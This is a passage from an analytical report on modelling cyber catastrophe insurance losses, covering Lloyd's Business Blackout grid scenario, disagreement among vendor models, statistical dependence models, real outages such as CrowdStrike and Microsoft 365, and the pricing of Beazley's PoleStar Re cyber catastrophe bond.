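| Companies that lose power | 10.5 | 22.6 | 38.8 |
| Companies elsewhere that depend on them | 3.7 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
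| Homeowners | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Organisers of cancelled events | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 21.4 | 40.0 | 71.1 |

Repairing the generators accounts for only $0.6 billion of the S1 total. The largest item is $6.8 billion for "suppliers extension", an addition to property insurance that covers lost business when a utility fails. The region has about 40,000 factories, data centres, large offices and other facilities, each with an insured value of around $50 million or more. The researchers assumed that 95% of the property insurance on these facilities includes the extension, and that a successful claim averages about $600,000 a day.

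The other claims arise from lawsuits, supply disruptions and spoiled food. Power companies sue the makers of the generators, control systems and security software. Shareholders sue directors who had no good plan for a blackout. An electronics company in California files a claim because its circuit boards come from a factory in Massachusetts that has no power. About 1.2 million households claim an average of $400 each for spoiled food. This total is the same in every variant of the scenario because each household loses the food in its freezer only once.

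The insured loss is still less than a tenth of the GDP loss, whereas insurance covered 57% of the damage from Hurricane Andrew. The share is lower partly because most people who suffer in a blackout have no insurance against it. Smaller businesses typically lack suppliers extension, and policies that include it usually leave the business to bear losses from the first 28 days, or less often the first 14 or 7. Some policies cover only accidents close to the property, and others exclude malicious cyberattacks. The rest of the difference arises because much of the GDP loss, such as the effect of weaker confidence a year later, doesn't fall on any particular policyholder.

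The ratio of insured loss to direct losses is much higher, at 35% in S1 and a little under a third in S2 and X1. Neither ratio is a true share, because the claims include items missing from both economic totals, such as compensation to shareholders for a fall in share prices.

The claims are also hard to reconcile with the restoration curve. Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 1* (2015) is a guide for insurers applying the scenario to their own policies. Under its rules for S1, a quarter of the eligible companies with suppliers extension cover lose at least 15 days of business, although 90% of the region has power after two weeks. Slow restarts could explain some of this gap. The lawsuits against directors involve companies that have no power for more than five weeks, but the restoration curve covers only 30 days.

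The estimate also depends heavily on how courts would interpret the policies. Suppliers extension covers power failures caused by fire, lightning, explosion or aircraft. The researchers assumed that courts would accept a burnt-out generator as fire damage, and they included fires and explosions in the scenario to make that more credible. After the 2003 blackout, US courts made one insurer pay for a supermarket company's spoiled food but rejected similar claims from other businesses. If insurers lost the disputes that the researchers expected them to win, the S1 total would rise by at least $5.5 billion, or about a quarter.

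### Deaths are in the story but not in the totals

The researchers describe older people dying of heat in nursing homes, treatment equipment failing in hospitals, traffic accidents, riots and contaminated drinking water. They write that deaths and injuries could reach "significant levels", but they give no death toll. They left compensation for deaths and injuries out of the insured loss because they expected it to be small, and their chart of insurance lines shows no change in life insurance claims.

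The shocks entered into the economic model also don't include deaths. A version of S1 in which 100 people die would therefore have the same GDP loss and insured loss as one in which 10,000 die. This matters little to an insurer checking its property policies, but it rules out a direct comparison with an epidemic, whose main harm is deaths.

### Where the 1-in-200 claim comes from

Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but "within the benchmark return period of 1:200", the level against which insurers must be resilient. According to an annex, the researchers chose the variants to roughly match the loss of power that accidents or bad weather might cause once in 50 years (S1), 100 years (S2) and 200 years (X1). The return periods therefore describe how often ordinary power cuts of similar size happen, not how often such an attack would.

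The researchers had little evidence about the attack itself. They concluded that criminals would find easier ways to make money, activists lacked the organisation, and hostile states had the means but also strong reasons to hold back, but they did not estimate a probability from these judgements.

The scenario also matches ordinary power cuts poorly. For the technical appendix, the researchers drew exceedance curves from 1,102 US outages between 2002 and 2014. On these curves, the scenario's variants have much shorter return periods than the ones they are supposed to represent.

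| Return period | Undelivered electricity on the curve | Matching variant | Undelivered electricity in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 45 TWh | S1 | 18.5 TWh |
| 1 in 100 | 89 TWh | S2 | 39.5 TWh |
| 1 in 200 | 178 TWh | X1 | 67.7 TWh |

The figures for the variants assume peak demand throughout, so the S1 figure is higher than the 9.85 TWh used for direct losses. On this curve, doubling the return period doubles the loss, as in a power law with a tail index of 1. By the same curve, X1 would be about a 1-in-75-year outage and S1 about a 1-in-20-year outage.

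But the curve rests on faulty data. Seven of the ten largest outages in the appendix are from thunderstorms in July 2012, all in one of the scenario's two grid regions. The appendix lists one of them as removing 330,000 megawatts and cutting off 153 million customers, but peak demand in both regions together was 194,000 megawatts, and only 93 million people live there.

The most likely explanation is that someone entered customer numbers in the megawatt column. Another July 2012 entry lists 103,000 megawatts and 480 customers, which would be much more plausible with the two numbers swapped. Without the seven storms, the largest outage on the list is from Hurricane Ike in 2008, at 3.7 TWh, a fifth of the S1 figure. A corrected curve would therefore probably make all three variants much rarer than the appendix implies, although even with correct data, 13 years of outages are a weak basis for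 a 1-in-200-year estimate.

### Why a scenario is not a loss curve

Even if better research showed the yearly chance of the S1 attack to be exactly 1 in 200, its insured loss of $21.4 billion would not be the 1-in-200 PML for cyber risk, because other attacks could cost as much or more. If there were ten of these, each with a rate of 0.001 a year, the combined rate would be 0.005 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.015. A loss of at least $21.4 billion would then have a return period of about 67 years, and the 1-in-200 PML would be higher. An EP curve needs losses and rates for the whole event set, and *Business Blackout* describes only one event and gives no rate for it.

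It is tempting to treat the three variants as three points on a curve. The yearly chance of a GDP loss of at least $243 billion would be 2%, of at least $544 billion 1%, and of at least $1,024 billion 0.5%. The average annual loss would then be at least

1% × 243 + 0.5% × 544 + 0.5% × 1,024 = $10.3 billion

That is a large yearly bill for a kind of attack that had never happened, and nothing in the outage data supports it.

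The exercise makes more sense as a stress test, which checks whether an insurer could pay if a particular event happened. For that purpose, the event only has to be plausible. In its guide for insurers, Lloyd's gives all insurers the same assumptions. An insurer lists the generators it covers in the region, selects the largest 7%, and assumes for S1 that the largest is a total loss and each of the others selected loses 30% of its value. There are no random draws, so two insurers with identical policies get identical answers.

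Adding up the insurers' answers is less reliable. An insurer that covers fewer than 14 generators must assume that its largest one is destroyed. If a hundred small insurers followed this rule, they could together report the loss of a hundred generators, twice as many as are lost in S1.

### What the scenario is useful for

*Business Blackout* is most useful for showing insurers where claims could come from. In its scenario, claims rise in 32 lines of insurance, including product recall, trade credit, airports and horses. The increase is major in four lines, among them commercial property and energy liability. Motor claims fall because people drive less. An insurer that looked only at its cyber policies would miss most of the claims. Many of the affected policies did not mention cyberattacks, which insurers call "silent" cyber cover, so the companies that sold them may never have charged for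 the risk.

Insurers can also use the scenario to settle some questions before a disaster, without estimating the probability of an attack. One is whether the failure of 50 generators counts as one event or 50, since each event can have its own deductible and limit. In a court case about damage to a metal recycling plant, the owner argued that a power cut had caused a series of separate events and claimed $3 million. The court counted one event, and the insurer owed $500,000.

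The objections mostly concern the dollar totals, but the severity of the attack is also a choice. The researchers picked 50 generators because that was enough to black out the region, then doubled the number for the extreme variant. They gave two reasons why an attack could not grow without limit. Power stations use different equipment, so the same method would fail at many of them, and most of the damaged generators would be repairable. Those reasons make a nationwide blackout less likely, but they don't show that 100 generators is a sensible upper limit.

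The scenario's inputs are also old, with peak demand from 2014 and policy wordings from 2015 or earlier. The largest claims depend on a few exclusions and waiting periods, so an insurer would have to redo the calculation with its current policies before using the results.

### Later scenarios and the present rules

Two years later, Lloyd's and the modelling company Cyence studied attacks on shared software rather than power stations. *Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017) describes one scenario in which activists sabotage the software that runs cloud services, and another in which criminals exploit a flaw in an operating system with 45% of the market. The average economic loss in the cloud scenario is $4.6 billion for a large event and $53.1 billion for an extreme one. In the operating system scenario, it is $9.7 billion for a large event and $28.7 billion for an extreme one.

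These losses are much smaller than those in *Business Blackout*, but they include only direct expenses and leave out property damage, injuries and lost customers. They are better compared with the blackout's direct losses of $61 billion to $223 billion. According to Maynard, insurance would cover 13% to 17% of the cloud losses and 7% of the others, although the rounded totals for the extreme cloud event give about 15%.

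Unlike the blackout figures, the 2017 estimates are averages over simulated years and come with ranges. This is a step towards the probabilistic cyber models that several companies now sell. The 95% range for the extreme cloud event runs from $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion, which gives some idea of how uncertain the single figures in *Business Blackout* are.

Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide also studied what would happen if a large cloud provider failed for three to six days. They estimated that US businesses would suffer economic losses of $5.3 billion to $19 billion and insured losses of $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion (Adriano, *Lloyd's: Major cloud shutdown could cost billions*). Lloyd's has since turned to broader scenarios, including a cyberattack on financial firms that could cost the world $3.5 trillion (CIR Magazine, *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*).

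Lloyd's also uses scenarios to supervise its own market. The compulsory events in its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* include cyber risk, alongside Florida windstorms and Japanese earthquakes. All syndicates must report their estimated losses from these events, and Lloyd's monitors the total.

Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026) requires each syndicate to forecast its losses from four cyber scenarios. For a syndicate with its own internal model, the loss from any one scenario before reinsurance may not exceed 80% of the syndicate's required capital and expected profit combined. The loss after reinsurance may not exceed 30%. If capital and profit total $100 million, the limit after reinsurance is $30 million.

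Besides running scenarios, syndicates must report to Lloyd's a 1-in-200 loss for all catastrophes that are not natural disasters, and their scenario forecasts should be consistent with their internal models. For syndicates with an internal model, Lloyd's also limits the 1-in-500 loss from all insurance claims, after reinsurance, to 135% of the 1-in-200 loss. Under a power law with a tail index of 1, this ratio would be 250%, so a syndicate exposed to such losses has to cap them with policy limits or reinsurance.

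The cyber scenarios go out of date quickly. In 2026 Rachel Turk, chief of market performance at Lloyd's, told Insurance Times that one of them was being replaced, probably by the fourth quarter, because the ways cyber losses can arise are "constantly changing".

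## How probabilistic cyber catastrophe models work

Unlike the Lloyd's blackout scenario, a probabilistic cyber model covers enough possible incidents to produce a whole EP curve. Insurers typically license these models from specialist firms. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) count three major suppliers in *Cyber insurance unpacked*. The best established models are those of CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's, which bought the modelling company RMS. For a study of catastrophe bonds, CyberCube (2024) simulated 50,000 years of incidents. Of those years, 250 have losses beyond the 1-in-200 level, so simulation noise is a minor problem. It is harder to establish whether the rates and losses in the event set are right.

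### From a cloud outage to an insurance claim

Modellers sort incidents into classes because each class causes losses differently. In a cloud outage, companies lose income because the provider that runs their systems stops working. Mass malware exploits a flaw in widely used software and disables the victims' own machines, often so that the attackers can demand a ransom. In a supplier compromise, attackers break into one software or IT company and use its access to reach its customers. Mass data theft may leave every system running, but victims have to pay for investigations, customer notifications and lawsuits.

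CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter used 23 scenarios in an early study of the US market. According to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk*, a long outage at a leading cloud provider would cost insurers $14.3 billion, and the theft of data from a large email provider would cost them $19.1 billion. The most expensive scenario, at $23.8 billion, was a mass loss of data through a leading operating system. It was also the least likely, with a return period of more than 300 years.

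Modellers next map the technology that insured companies share, by linking each company to its cloud providers, software and IT suppliers. CyberCube's database covers millions of companies and thousands of "points of technology failure". The map has gaps, because insurers rarely know who supplies a company's suppliers. For example, a retailer may keep its main system with one provider and its backup with another, without realising that both providers rely on the same login service.

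Modellers then set the frequency of each event. They have a fair amount of data on single companies. For example, Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis analysed 5,500 cyber claims from 95 countries. Those claims help modellers estimate what an incident costs one company, but are of little use for estimating how often one incident hits thousands of companies. To estimate that frequency, modellers combine data on smaller past incidents with intelligence about attackers and a good deal of expert judgment.

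The footprint is the share of companies that an event hits. For malware, a modeller might estimate that 40% of companies use the flawed software, that 25% of those have not installed the fix, and that the malware reaches 10% of these unpatched companies. The footprint is then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 1% of all companies. If all three true values are double the estimates, the true footprint is 8%.

The last steps are to estimate the length of the outage and each company's loss, then apply the policy terms. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, of which 3,000 depend on one cloud provider. When the provider fails, 1,800 switch to a fallback and the other 1,200 halt, each losing $10,000 an hour. Their policies have a 12-hour waiting period, so the insurer pays only for losses after the first 12 hours, up to $1 million per company.

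| Length of outage | Loss per company | Insurer pays per company | Total loss to the companies | Total insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $100,000 | $0 | $120 million | $0 |
| 36 hours | $360,000 | $240,000 | $432 million | $288 million |
| 7 days | $1,680,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,016 million | $1,200 million |

The insured loss is zero for the first 12 hours of the outage, rises steadily for the next 100 hours, and then stays at $1.2 billion however long the outage lasts.

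Policy exclusions can change a model's results as much as any engineering assumption. Many policies exclude attacks by states, and some also limit cover for "widespread events", which hit many companies through a shared cause. CyberCube found that the strictest widespread-event wordings would cut the 1-in-100-year loss for US cyber insurers by 55% to 65%, according to the trade publication Insurance Insider US. The insurers' customers would bear the difference. To model an exclusion for state attacks, modelers also have to estimate the probability that investigators will trace an attack to a government and that a court will accept their evidence.

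### Why claims arrive together

A hypothetical portfolio shows how a shared weakness changes a loss curve. An insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an average 1% chance of a claim per year. In the first version, the claims are independent. In the second, attackers exploit a shared flaw in one year out of 100, and each company has a 50% chance of a claim that year. In the other 99 years, the chance is about 0.5%, which keeps the average at 1%.

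| | Independent claims | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims a year | 10 | 10 |
| 1-in-50-year number of claims | 17 | 11 |
| 1-in-200-year number of claims | 19 | 500 |

The shared flaw makes the 1-in-200 year 26 times worse but ordinary years better. An insurer with ten years of records has a 90% chance of never having seen the flaw exploited. In that case, it would have received about five claims a year and might well estimate the risk at half its true size.

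Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022) review the mathematics of cyber risk in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*. They call a risk systematic if a common cause, such as a shared flaw, hits many companies that need not have any contact with each other, and systemic if the trouble spreads from one company to the next. Isolated incidents are idiosyncratic, and an ordinary Poisson process is adequate for modeling them, provided that its rate can change over time.

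One way to represent a common cause is to make the rate itself random, which statisticians call a Cox process. The computer draws the state of the world for the year, such as whether attackers have found a serious flaw, and then draws the number of incidents at the rate that goes with it. If Λ is the random expected number of incidents in the year, the variance of the actual number N is

Var(N) = E[Λ] + Var(Λ)

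A Poisson process with a fixed rate has only the E[Λ] term. The extra term from a varying rate doesn't shrink relative to the average when the insurer adds more companies that share the same weakness.

Zeller and Scherer's model, which the review describes, treats attacks as a marked point process. Each attack is a point in time with two labels, or marks: its strength and the subset of companies that it affects. A modeller can then assume that it harms only those companies in the subset whose defences are too weak. The total loss for the year is

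L = Σ (over attacks j) Σ (over companies i in S_j) loss_i(M_j)

where M_j is the strength of attack j and S_j is the set of companies it affects. This has much the same form as a vendor's event set. The attacks themselves can be independent while the claims are not, because several claims come from the same attack. Zeller and Scherer restrict some attacks to particular industries, so two hospitals are more likely to have a claim together than a hospital and a shipyard. Their paper sets out the framework but does not fit it to real data.

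In both of these approaches, one attack does not make the next more likely. A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, adds that possibility. Its rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ φ(t − T_n), summed over all past incidents

Here μ(t) is the background rate, T_n is the time of incident n, and φ is the temporary rise in the rate after each incident. A successful ransomware attack, for example, might reveal a method that other criminals copy over the following weeks. If each incident directly sets off an average of 0.5 more incidents, the average cluster has 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 incidents, and if it sets off 0.9, the average cluster has 10. Statisticians have fitted Hawkes processes to records of data breaches, but a Hawkes process describes only when incidents occur, so the modeller still has to explain how they spread.

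Epidemic models describe the spread directly. The simplest divides N devices into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and follows the numbers over time:

dS/dt = −τSI

dI/dt = τSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The parameter τ measures how easily the malware passes between devices, and γ measures how quickly people clean infected devices. Early in the outbreak, each infected device infects τN/γ others. If that number is below 1, the outbreak dies out. At 1.2 it eventually infects 31% of devices, and at 2 it infects 80%, so a moderate error in either parameter can greatly change the predicted size of the outbreak. Hillairet and Lopez, whose work the review also covers, fitted these equations to WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in May 2017. They assumed that an insurer's customers become infected at a rate of τI(t), where I(t) is the number of infected devices worldwide.

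That version lets any device infect any other. A network model restricts the spread to real connections. Losses then depend strongly on the network's shape, and differ greatly between a star, in which every company is linked to one central supplier, and a set of separate clusters. An exact description of an infection that can recur takes 2^N − 1 equations for N companies. Ten companies need 1,023 equations, and 300 need more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Modellers therefore use simulations or approximations. Awiszus and colleagues found that insurance researchers had used network models to compare possible structures but had not calibrated them to real events.

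A copula describes how companies' losses are related without modelling the cause. The modeller converts each company's loss to a rank between 0 and 1, where 0.99 is a 1-in-100 result, and the copula specifies how likely the ranks are to be high together. In the invented portfolio, the chance that two given companies both claim in the same year is 0.01% if claims are independent and 0.25% with the shared flaw. A Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution, tends to make extreme losses at several companies at once too rare. The t-copula and the Gumbel copula allow more of these joint extremes. Choosing among these copulas requires data on joint extremes, which cyber insurers have very little of.

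### How far the vendors disagree

The most recent published comparison of several vendors' models is in Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025). The broker built a portfolio to represent the world's cyber insurance in 2024, with $16.6 billion of premiums, and ran it through all three models with settings as similar as it could make them. These are the insured losses, in billions of dollars:

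| Region | Return period | CyberCube | Cyence | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1 in 50 | 24.9 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| World | 1 in 200 | 45.6 | 24.1 | 20.1 |
| North America | 1 in 50 | 15.5 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| North America | 1 in 200 | 29.3 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Europe | 1 in 200 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1 in 200 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 5.1 |

CyberCube's worldwide loss estimate is 3.7 times Moody's at the 1-in-50-year level and 2.3 times at the 1-in-200-year level. By comparison, the highest of four hurricane model estimates for the Texan windstorm association was only about 1.4 to 1.5 times the lowest. A cyber loss of roughly $24 billion is about a 1-in-50-year event in CyberCube's model, a 1-in-200-year event in Cyence's, and rarer still in Moody's.

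Guy Carpenter found that the models differ mainly in how many companies an average event hits, and to a lesser extent in how often events happen. In all three, ransomware and other malware are the largest source of extreme losses. Their estimates are fairly close for data theft, which has many precedents, and furthest apart for cloud outages. CyberCube treats a catastrophic cloud outage as about as costly as a malware outbreak, while Moody's gives cloud events the lowest losses of the three. Depending on the model, companies' own lost income makes up 13% to 46% of the 1-in-200 loss, and income lost through suppliers' failures makes up another 17% to 35%.

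Of the insured companies' characteristics, revenue affects the disagreement most, especially for extreme losses. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the lens* (2024) found that industry and country matter less for these losses because a very large event hits companies of all kinds at once.

Spreading business across regions also does little to reduce extreme losses in the cyber models. In CyberCube's model, the 1-in-200 losses of the four regions, including a small one for the rest of the world, add up to only 3% more than the worldwide 1-in-200 loss. The difference is below 1% in Cyence's model and 15% in Moody's. For property insurance, Verisk's regional 1-in-250 losses add up to 51% more than its worldwide figure. If the cyber models are right, expanding from America into Europe therefore protects an insurer much less against bad cyber years than against bad storm years. However, Guy Carpenter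 considers the models' differences between regions too small to be realistic.

The vendors' loss estimates show little sign of converging. RMS (2019) took part in the first side-by-side comparison of losses from several cyber models, which covered 46 US companies, and reported no consensus on extreme events. In Guy Carpenter's 2023 comparison, estimates of worldwide losses ranged from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion at the 1-in-50 level and from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion at the 1-in-200 level (Carrier Management, 2023). The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest has since fallen from 4.4 to 3.7 at the 1-in-50 level and risen from 2.1 to 2.3 at the 1-in-200 level. The estimated losses have also risen, partly because companies bought more cover and partly because the vendors revised their models.

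Comparing modelled losses with premiums gives a rough check on how much one vendor's estimates can change. In the early study with 23 scenarios, the 1-in-200 US loss was over $16 billion, more than six times the $2.6 billion of premiums. CyberCube's 2025 figure for North America is 2.8 times the region's premiums. Steep price increases in 2021 and 2022 explain part of the fall, but an insurer that set its capital by the earlier ratio would have held more than twice as much per dollar of premium as one using the 2025 ratio.

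CyberCube has replaced the version of its model that Guy Carpenter tested. Insurtech Insights' *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6* reports that 75% of the 40 largest US and European cyber insurers use the company's analytics. An error in its model could therefore affect much of the market at once. Guy Carpenter's comparison doesn't include Verisk, which offers a platform on which insurers can run several independent cyber models side by side. Insurers can use it to see where the models disagree, but not to determine which one to believe.

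### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365

NotPetya is the closest thing to a real cyber catastrophe. In June 2017, attackers hid malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies. The US government blamed the Russian military and put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The attack combined a supplier compromise with self-spreading malware, which supports the modellers' choice of event classes, and its international spread supports their view that borders offer little protection.

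NotPetya was also a real case of "silent" cyber cover. Currat and colleagues note that most of the insured losses from such attacks have fallen on property policies. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that NotPetya was an act of war, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the war exclusion did not apply. Insurers have since rewritten many of these clauses, so the same damage from the same malware would produce a different insured loss today.

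On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices with a faulty software update, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Guy Carpenter reports that 90% of the affected systems were running again within 12 hours, roughly the length of a typical waiting period, so insurers paid far less than many had feared. This is much as modellers would expect, and it matches the invented cloud example, in which a short outage costs companies a great deal and their insurers almost nothing.

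The event sets did worse. Guy Carpenter found that the vendors did little to model accidental failures, even though the CrowdStrike outage was one of the largest IT outages in history. The vendors largely had no rate for such an event that could be checked against the outage.

Microsoft 365, an online office suite that includes email, failed on 12 November 2026 after an error during a network upgrade. Severe disruption lasted about 18 hours and the whole incident about 38, both longer than the usual insurance waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports early estimates of the insured loss. CyberCube expected less than $100 million, with $350 million as a cautious upper limit. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure $700 million. *Microsoft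 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports a range of $100 million to $1 billion from the investment firm Euler ILS Partners.

Even $1 billion is only 15% of the lowest 1-in-50 loss in Guy Carpenter's comparison and 4% of the highest. CyberCube says the loss is this small because most companies can take orders and payments without email, and staff can telephone each other. Many policies also cover a supplier's failure only if an attacker caused it. Guy Carpenter (2026) had already written in January, before the outage, that insured losses depend as much on how companies organise their critical work as on the size of the failure.

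The estimates differed by a factor of ten even though everybody knew which service had failed and for how long. The rate of the event therefore played no part in the disagreement, and the footprint was much less uncertain than it would be in a forecast. Vendors' models differ by less than this on the 1-in-200 loss. The estimators were working quickly and with different methods, and claims will narrow the range, but the cost per company is evidently a large source of uncertainty.

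The number of organisations affected by a cyberattack doesn't reliably indicate the insured loss. Guy Carpenter's preliminary figures put the insured loss from the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, at $500 million for about 2,620 organisations. They put the loss from the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, at $50 million for about 63,000 organisations. The loss per organisation was therefore roughly $190,000 for MOVEit and $800 for Change Healthcare. Henderson and colleagues measured past events by their number of victims and scaled up to a $100 billion catastrophe. The difference between these two attacks is a reason to treat that step with caution.

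### What ten quiet years can prove

No cyber event has yet come near the modelled 1-in-200 loss. Each year without a major event provides some information about the risk, as Stephen Clark of Guidewire Cyence points out in *Behind the Firewall*, but a single year provides very little.

Suppose someone gives equal credence to CyberCube's estimate that a loss of about $24 billion has a 1 in 50 chance each year and Cyence's estimate that the chance is 1 in 200. The probability of ten years without such a loss is 82% if CyberCube is right and 95% if Cyence is right. After ten years without one, Bayes' rule moves the credences from 50/50 to about 54/46 in favour of Cyence.

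Statisticians can also use years without a catastrophe to estimate an upper limit on the yearly rate. If no events occur in n years, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, or one every three to four years. To show in this way that the rate is no more than 1 in 200 a year, insurers would need 600 years without a catastrophe, and computers and attackers would have to stay the same throughout.

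Estimates of somewhat smaller losses are only a little easier to test. Using the sixth version of CyberCube's model, Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) estimates that once every 10 to 18 years, on average, cyber insurers will have a year as bad as US property insurers had in 2005, when Hurricane Katrina struck. Cyber losses in 2017 (NotPetya and WannaCry) and 2024 (CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare) were well below that level. But even if the estimate is right, the chance of a decade with no such year is between 35% and 56%.

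Near misses are much better evidence about the separate parts of a model. Each one shows how many of a supplier's customers actually stopped working, how fast they recovered, what an hour of downtime cost and how courts read the policies. A vendor can run a recent outage through its model and compare the result with the claims, without waiting for a 1-in-200-year event. If the model gives five times the actual loss for an 18-hour email failure, something in it is wrong.

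This kind of test provides little evidence about the cost of long outages, where insurers most need it, because outages shorter than the waiting period produce few claims. Losses on the first day may also be a poor guide to losses in the second week, when companies run out of cash or discover that their backups don't work.

### Counterfactuals and limits on spread

Modellers reply that they can use more than the loss record. In counterfactual analysis, they start from a real incident and change one thing at a time, such as its length or the number of systems it hits. The Microsoft outage had about 18 hours of severe disruption, which leaves 6 to 10 hours after the waiting period. If the severe phase had lasted 36 hours, 24 to 28 hours would have counted, making these claims about three to four times as large before any policy reached its limit. A modeller could also replace CrowdStrike's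 faulty update with one that erased data, and use past ransomware claims to estimate the cost of restoring the machines.

Altering a real event is considerably better than inventing a catastrophe, because most of the inputs are observed. But it only estimates the size of the altered event, not how often such an event would happen. Nobody knows whether a 36-hour failure is twice or fifty times as rare as an 18-hour one, and Currat and colleagues note that experts still have to judge how plausible such variants are.

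The other part of the reply is that engineering limits the spread. Malware written for one operating system usually can't run on another, cloud providers divide their data centres into separate regions, and companies switch to telephones or paper. Even the CrowdStrike outage affected only 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines by Microsoft's count. Jon Laux of CyberCube says the Microsoft outage is a reminder that some layers of technology are more critical to businesses than others.

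These limits are good reasons to reject a model in which one attack stops every computer in the world. They are weaker reasons to rule out events between that extreme and the largest on record. Three providers run over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, according to Currat and colleagues, and each had a significant outage in 2025. Ordinary good practice doesn't always protect companies either. The CrowdStrike update reached them because they had bought security software and let it update automatically. The limits also change with technology, and AI that finds software flaws faster than companies can fix them would weaken one of the most important limits.

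Modellers who agree on how large losses could be can still produce different EP curves if they disagree on how likely those losses are. Suppose two modellers accept that the worst plausible cloud failure would cost insurers $30 billion and that no other event could cost more than $5 billion. If one gives the failure a rate of 0.01 a year, the 1-in-200 loss is $30 billion. If the other gives it a rate of 0.001, the 1-in-200 loss from a single event is at most $5 billion. After a stress test in 2022, Britain's insurance regulator asked the market to work towards a consensus on the likelihood of extreme cyber losses.

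## What cyber catastrophe bonds reveal about the loss curve

When an insurer sells a catastrophe bond in several layers, the probabilities it gives investors are points on its own EP curve. Beazley, a London insurer, raised $300 million in this way in December 2025 through a special-purpose company called PoleStar Re. The bond runs to the end of 2028 and pays if a single cyber event costs Beazley more than a set amount. RMS modelled the risk. According to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*, the three layers run from $500 million to $600 million, from there to $1 billion, and from there to $1.4 billion. The probabilities that a loss reaches each layer give three points:

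| Loss to Beazley from one event | Chance of exceeding it in a year | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2.33% | 43 years |
| $600 million | 1.81% | 55 years |
| $1 billion | 0.98% | 102 years |

### A layer's expected loss is the average height of the curve

Artemis also lists each layer's expected loss, which is the share of their money that investors lose in an average modelled year. This provides a check on the curve between the known points.

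Divide the lowest layer into 100 slices of $1 million. Investors lose the slice just above $550 million only if an event costs more than about $550 million, so the expected loss on that slice is $1 million times the height of the curve there. Averaging over all the slices gives the average height of the curve across the layer:

expected loss = 1/(b − a) × ∫ P(L > x) dx, from x = a to x = b

Here a is the attachment point, b is the exhaustion point and L is the largest loss from one event in the year. (Two events that both reach the same layer in one year are too rare to matter.)

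If the curve were a straight line between $500 million and $600 million, its average height would be the mean of its heights at the two ends, (2.33% + 1.81%)/2 = 2.07%. The stated expected loss is slightly lower, at 2.05%. For the layer from $600 million to $1 billion, the mean is 1.40% and the stated expected loss is 1.31%.

The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so it lies below the straight line between its end points. The second gap is larger because the curve drops further below the line over a wide layer. Joining the same end points with a power law gives 2.05% and 1.32%, almost exactly the stated figures.

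For the top layer, Artemis gives an expected loss of 0.82% but no exhaustion probability. If the probability fell in a straight line from 0.98% at the bottom of the layer, it would have to reach 0.66% at the top to average 0.82%. Because the actual curve sags below a straight line, the exhaustion probability is slightly higher, at about 0.69%, so a loss above $1.4 billion has a return period of roughly 145 years. Even the top layer is therefore exhausted before losses reach the 1-in-200-year level that insurance regulators use.

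### Why the curve cannot be extended

Between $500 million and $1 billion, the average tail index is

ln(2.33/0.98) / ln(1,000/500) = 1.25

so a loss twice as large is about 2.4 times rarer. It is tempting to continue the line. At the same index, Beazley would lose more than $10 billion from one event about once in 1,800 years.

That figure is meaningless because one event can't cost Beazley more than the combined limits of the policies it hits. If those limits came to $6 billion, the chance of a $10 billion loss would be zero, and the curve would steepen well before $6 billion because many customers would already have claimed the maximum. Even within the bond's range, the index falls from about 1.4 in the lowest layer to about 1.2 in the middle one and close to 1 in the top one.

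The index can't measure the economic loss or the number of deaths either, because Beazley's curve covers only what its own policies pay. The curve also leaves out other insurers' losses. If Beazley loses $500 million, other insurers will lose money too, but the amount depends on whose customers the event hits. Dividing Beazley's loss by its market share would give only a rough estimate of the industry's loss, because a flaw in hospital software would spread claims among insurers quite differently from a flaw in banking software.

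All these points come from one model, so they are not evidence that the model is right. The Moody's model, which comes from RMS, gave the lowest worldwide losses in Guy Carpenter's comparison. The bond's price provides some separate information, because investors who distrust the model can ask for a higher return.

### What investors charge

The spread is the yearly premium Beazley pays, as a percentage of the investors' money. The price multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss.

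| Layer | Amount raised | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple | Spread minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million to $600 million | $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 | 8.45 points |
| $600 million to $1 billion | $100 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 | 7.69 points |
| $1 billion to $1.4 billion | $140 million | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 | 6.18 points |

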